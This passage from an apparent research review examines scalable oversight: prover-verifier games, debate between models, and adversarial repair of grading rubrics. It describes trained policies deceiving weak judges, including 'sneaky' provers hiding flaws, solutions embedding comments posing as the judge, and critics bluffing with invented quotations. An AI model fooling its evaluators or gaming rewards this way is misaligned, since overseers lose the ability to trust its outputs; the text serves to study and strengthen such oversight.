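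Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each, and made nearly 16,000 judgments in all. A prover trained only to get the right answer became the best at mathematics, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimized ones. In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over the rounds, and by the end they were as accurate on these as on the original model's solutions. The helpful prover was much better at mathematics than the original model but worse than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax.

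People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, which would mean that making the verifier more robust also leads to flaws that humans find harder to spot. But the pilot had only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

All of this work used models from the GPT-4 family on easy problems with known answers. The 2026 follow-up *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* first trains a solver for correctness, then trains a separate "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. This improved legibility without lowering accuracy, though legibility was assessed qualitatively. The researchers left human evaluation to future work, so the follow-up does not extend the 2024 finding about people.

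### What retraining fixes and what it leaves

Prompt search tests a fixed judge. In a prover-verifier game, an exploit of one verifier becomes a training example for the next, so the important question is whether each repair makes all attacks harder or only the last one. Liu and colleagues put warnings in the judge's prompt, but these did not stop even the known exploit. Lyu and colleagues' policies switched to another flaw when a rule blocked the first. Retraining worked better than warnings or rules, but not with every kind of adversary.

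Kirchner and colleagues also tried provers with no roles, rewarded only by the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a judge. Retraining the verifier on their solutions generally delayed overoptimization by the same kind of prover, but made the verifier more robust to the other two attacks only some of the time. The flawed pilot found no significant change in human accuracy. Retraining a verifier against one kind of attack may not protect it against another.

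Training also failed with a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the prover's role, however convincing the solution was. The helpful and sneaky provers soon developed such distinct styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart. The verifier became easier to fool between rounds 1 and 3, and the researchers suspect that it learned to recognize the styles instead of the mistakes.

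Examples from a prompt search could cause the same problem. An optimized prompt tends to put the same feature in every answer, like the fixed opening in Wahi's contract reviews. A judge retrained on those answers might learn only to reject that opening. Adding good answers with the same opening would help, because the judge could no longer tell good from bad by the opening alone.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Poor training settings could also explain either result.

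### Debate with prompted models

Debate leaves the judge unchanged and gives it an opponent's arguments. Most experiments have prompted the debaters rather than trained them, so these experiments test whether arguments help a weaker judge but don't test whether the judge withstands optimization.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much the capability gap matters. They had prompted models play four games, each with a supervisor and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model an Elo rating in each role. With ratings $E_G$ for the supervisor and $E_H$ for the opponent, the supervisor's chance of winning is

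$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. More capable judges did better at debate on most question sets. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because they argued on both sides. In a game of planting and spotting hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor.

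Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of success when the target model is 400 points above the first supervisor. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each supervised model then supervises a stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. Debate's estimate is highest mostly because its rules let a judge who picks a side at random be right 50% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that adversaries fine-tuned to deceive would be more realistic than prompted ones, but they could not fine-tune many of the commercial models.

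Knowing that a judge is weaker in general ability than the model it judges is not enough to tell whether criticism will help it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a prompted model proposed a solution to a coding or logic puzzle, and a prompted critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the judge's macro-F1 improved compared with a set-up where the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

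| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by critic's model alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

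Among the coding pairs, debate produced no gain where the gap in solving ability was widest and a large gain where it was narrowest. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the three pairs that benefited, the rate of false positives, which a policy could exploit, fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairs is a small sample, as the researchers say, and the two conditions always held or failed together.

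Debate may help people more reliably than it helps models. Carro, Mester and colleagues prompted two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue over unfamiliar scientific topics (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among model judges without any special set-up for prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

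The human result is encouraging but modest. By design, about half of the participants began with a false general belief, which lowered the starting figure. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, in which case 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. A weighted vote across several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining language-model judges significantly improved their accuracy. When identical models deliberated, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, so adding copies of a judge to a panel is a doubtful safeguard.

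### Debate with trained models

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the debaters and kept the judge fixed. Their policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If a fraction r of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r.

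Without a critic, the policy quickly learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a policy rewarded using an answer key. Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge instead of the answer key. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two extra points, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

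The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, critics bluffed and invented quotations. Adding a rebuttal from the solver then brought accuracy nearly back to the normal judge's level.

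Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues had a less favorable result. Kenton and colleagues report that training raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They write that a key difference between the two set-ups is that the policy in that study had almost mastered its problems before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the policy by limiting the length of its reasoning. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues that used best-of-n sampling instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little more.

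These results give reason to doubt that prompted debate predicts how trained debate will work. In the DeepMind experiments, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic, or did worse. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt attacked and nitpicked, because the reward depended only on defeating the solver.

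### Repairing rubrics with prompted attacks

A prompted adversary can still be useful before training, when there is time to fix the flaws it finds. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, that starts with a rubric written by a language model for a single question. An attacker model then writes an answer designed to meet every criterion despite a serious defect. If the rubric gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change.

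The first rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only the city's name. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repaired rubric also checked the extra fact.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the better answer scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for the unrepaired rubrics. Much of the gain depended on having the attacker write deliberately bad answers that met the rubric. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.80% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but did not try to make them bad.

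RubricArmor still had an advantage after training, but a smaller one. The researchers trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on 2,000 user requests and compared the results on five measures. RubricArmor beat the next best method by 0.1 to 1.6 points in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It also led on every measure that corrected for length or style, so longer answers and heavier formatting are unlikely to explain the gains.

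Yang and colleagues call the corrected scores only indirect evidence that the policies gamed the repaired rubrics less. A direct test would have measured whether the gap between the training reward and an independent gold score grew more slowly than with unrepaired rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded the trained policies, so a bias in that model could also have affected the comparison. The rubric doesn't change once training starts, so the method can't repair a flaw that the policy starts to exploit later. The researchers add that mistakes by the judge that confirms defects can carry over into the rubric.

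### A minimum standard or false confidence

Prompt search could borrow the sneaky prover's goal. Instead of raising the judge's score in general, a developer would take problems with known answers and search for instructions that produce wrong answers the judge accepts. Nobody seems to have compared such a search with a full prover-verifier game, so what follows is analysis. If $\pi_p$ is the policy under prompt p, then

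$$\max_{p \text{ tried}} \text{FPR}(\pi_p) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} \text{FPR}(\pi)$$

where the right side covers every policy that could face the judge. If the search finds a prompt under which the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers, the worst case is at least 60%. If the best prompt reaches only 2%, the worst case could be anything from 2% to 100%.

Because of that asymmetry, a judge should at minimum withstand a few hundred prompted attacks before it supervises a stronger model. This test requires few resources. Elasky and colleagues propose a similarly simple check before using debate. They measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. RubricArmor's results show that attacks can also improve a grader.

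The opposing worry is that developers will trust a pass too much. Suppose 40 of 100 judges have a flaw that training would exploit, and a search exposes 20 of them without false alarms. Of the 80 judges that pass, 20 are still flawed, so a pass lowers the risk from 40% to 25%. If the search exposes only 10, the risk after a pass is 33%. A developer who treats either figure as zero, and therefore trains longer or drops other checks, may end up worse off than one who never ran the search.

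The prover-verifier experiments give some reason to expect a low detection rate. The sneaky prover began each round as an adversary prompted to hide a flaw, and it needed further training to find wrong solutions as convincing as the correct ones. The original model had been only lightly fine-tuned on mathematics, so a current chat model would probably follow such an instruction much better. Kirchner and colleagues did not consider even trained attacks enough to call a verifier sound, and they describe their own tests as far from complete.

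The minimum standard seems worth having if judges that pass it then face a stronger test before any long training run. Developers should also repeat the search during training, because a policy halfway through can write more convincing wrong answers than the model it started from. They could give each saved version of the policy the same instruction to deceive the judge, on problems with known answers, and stop training if the judge begins to accept more wrong answers.
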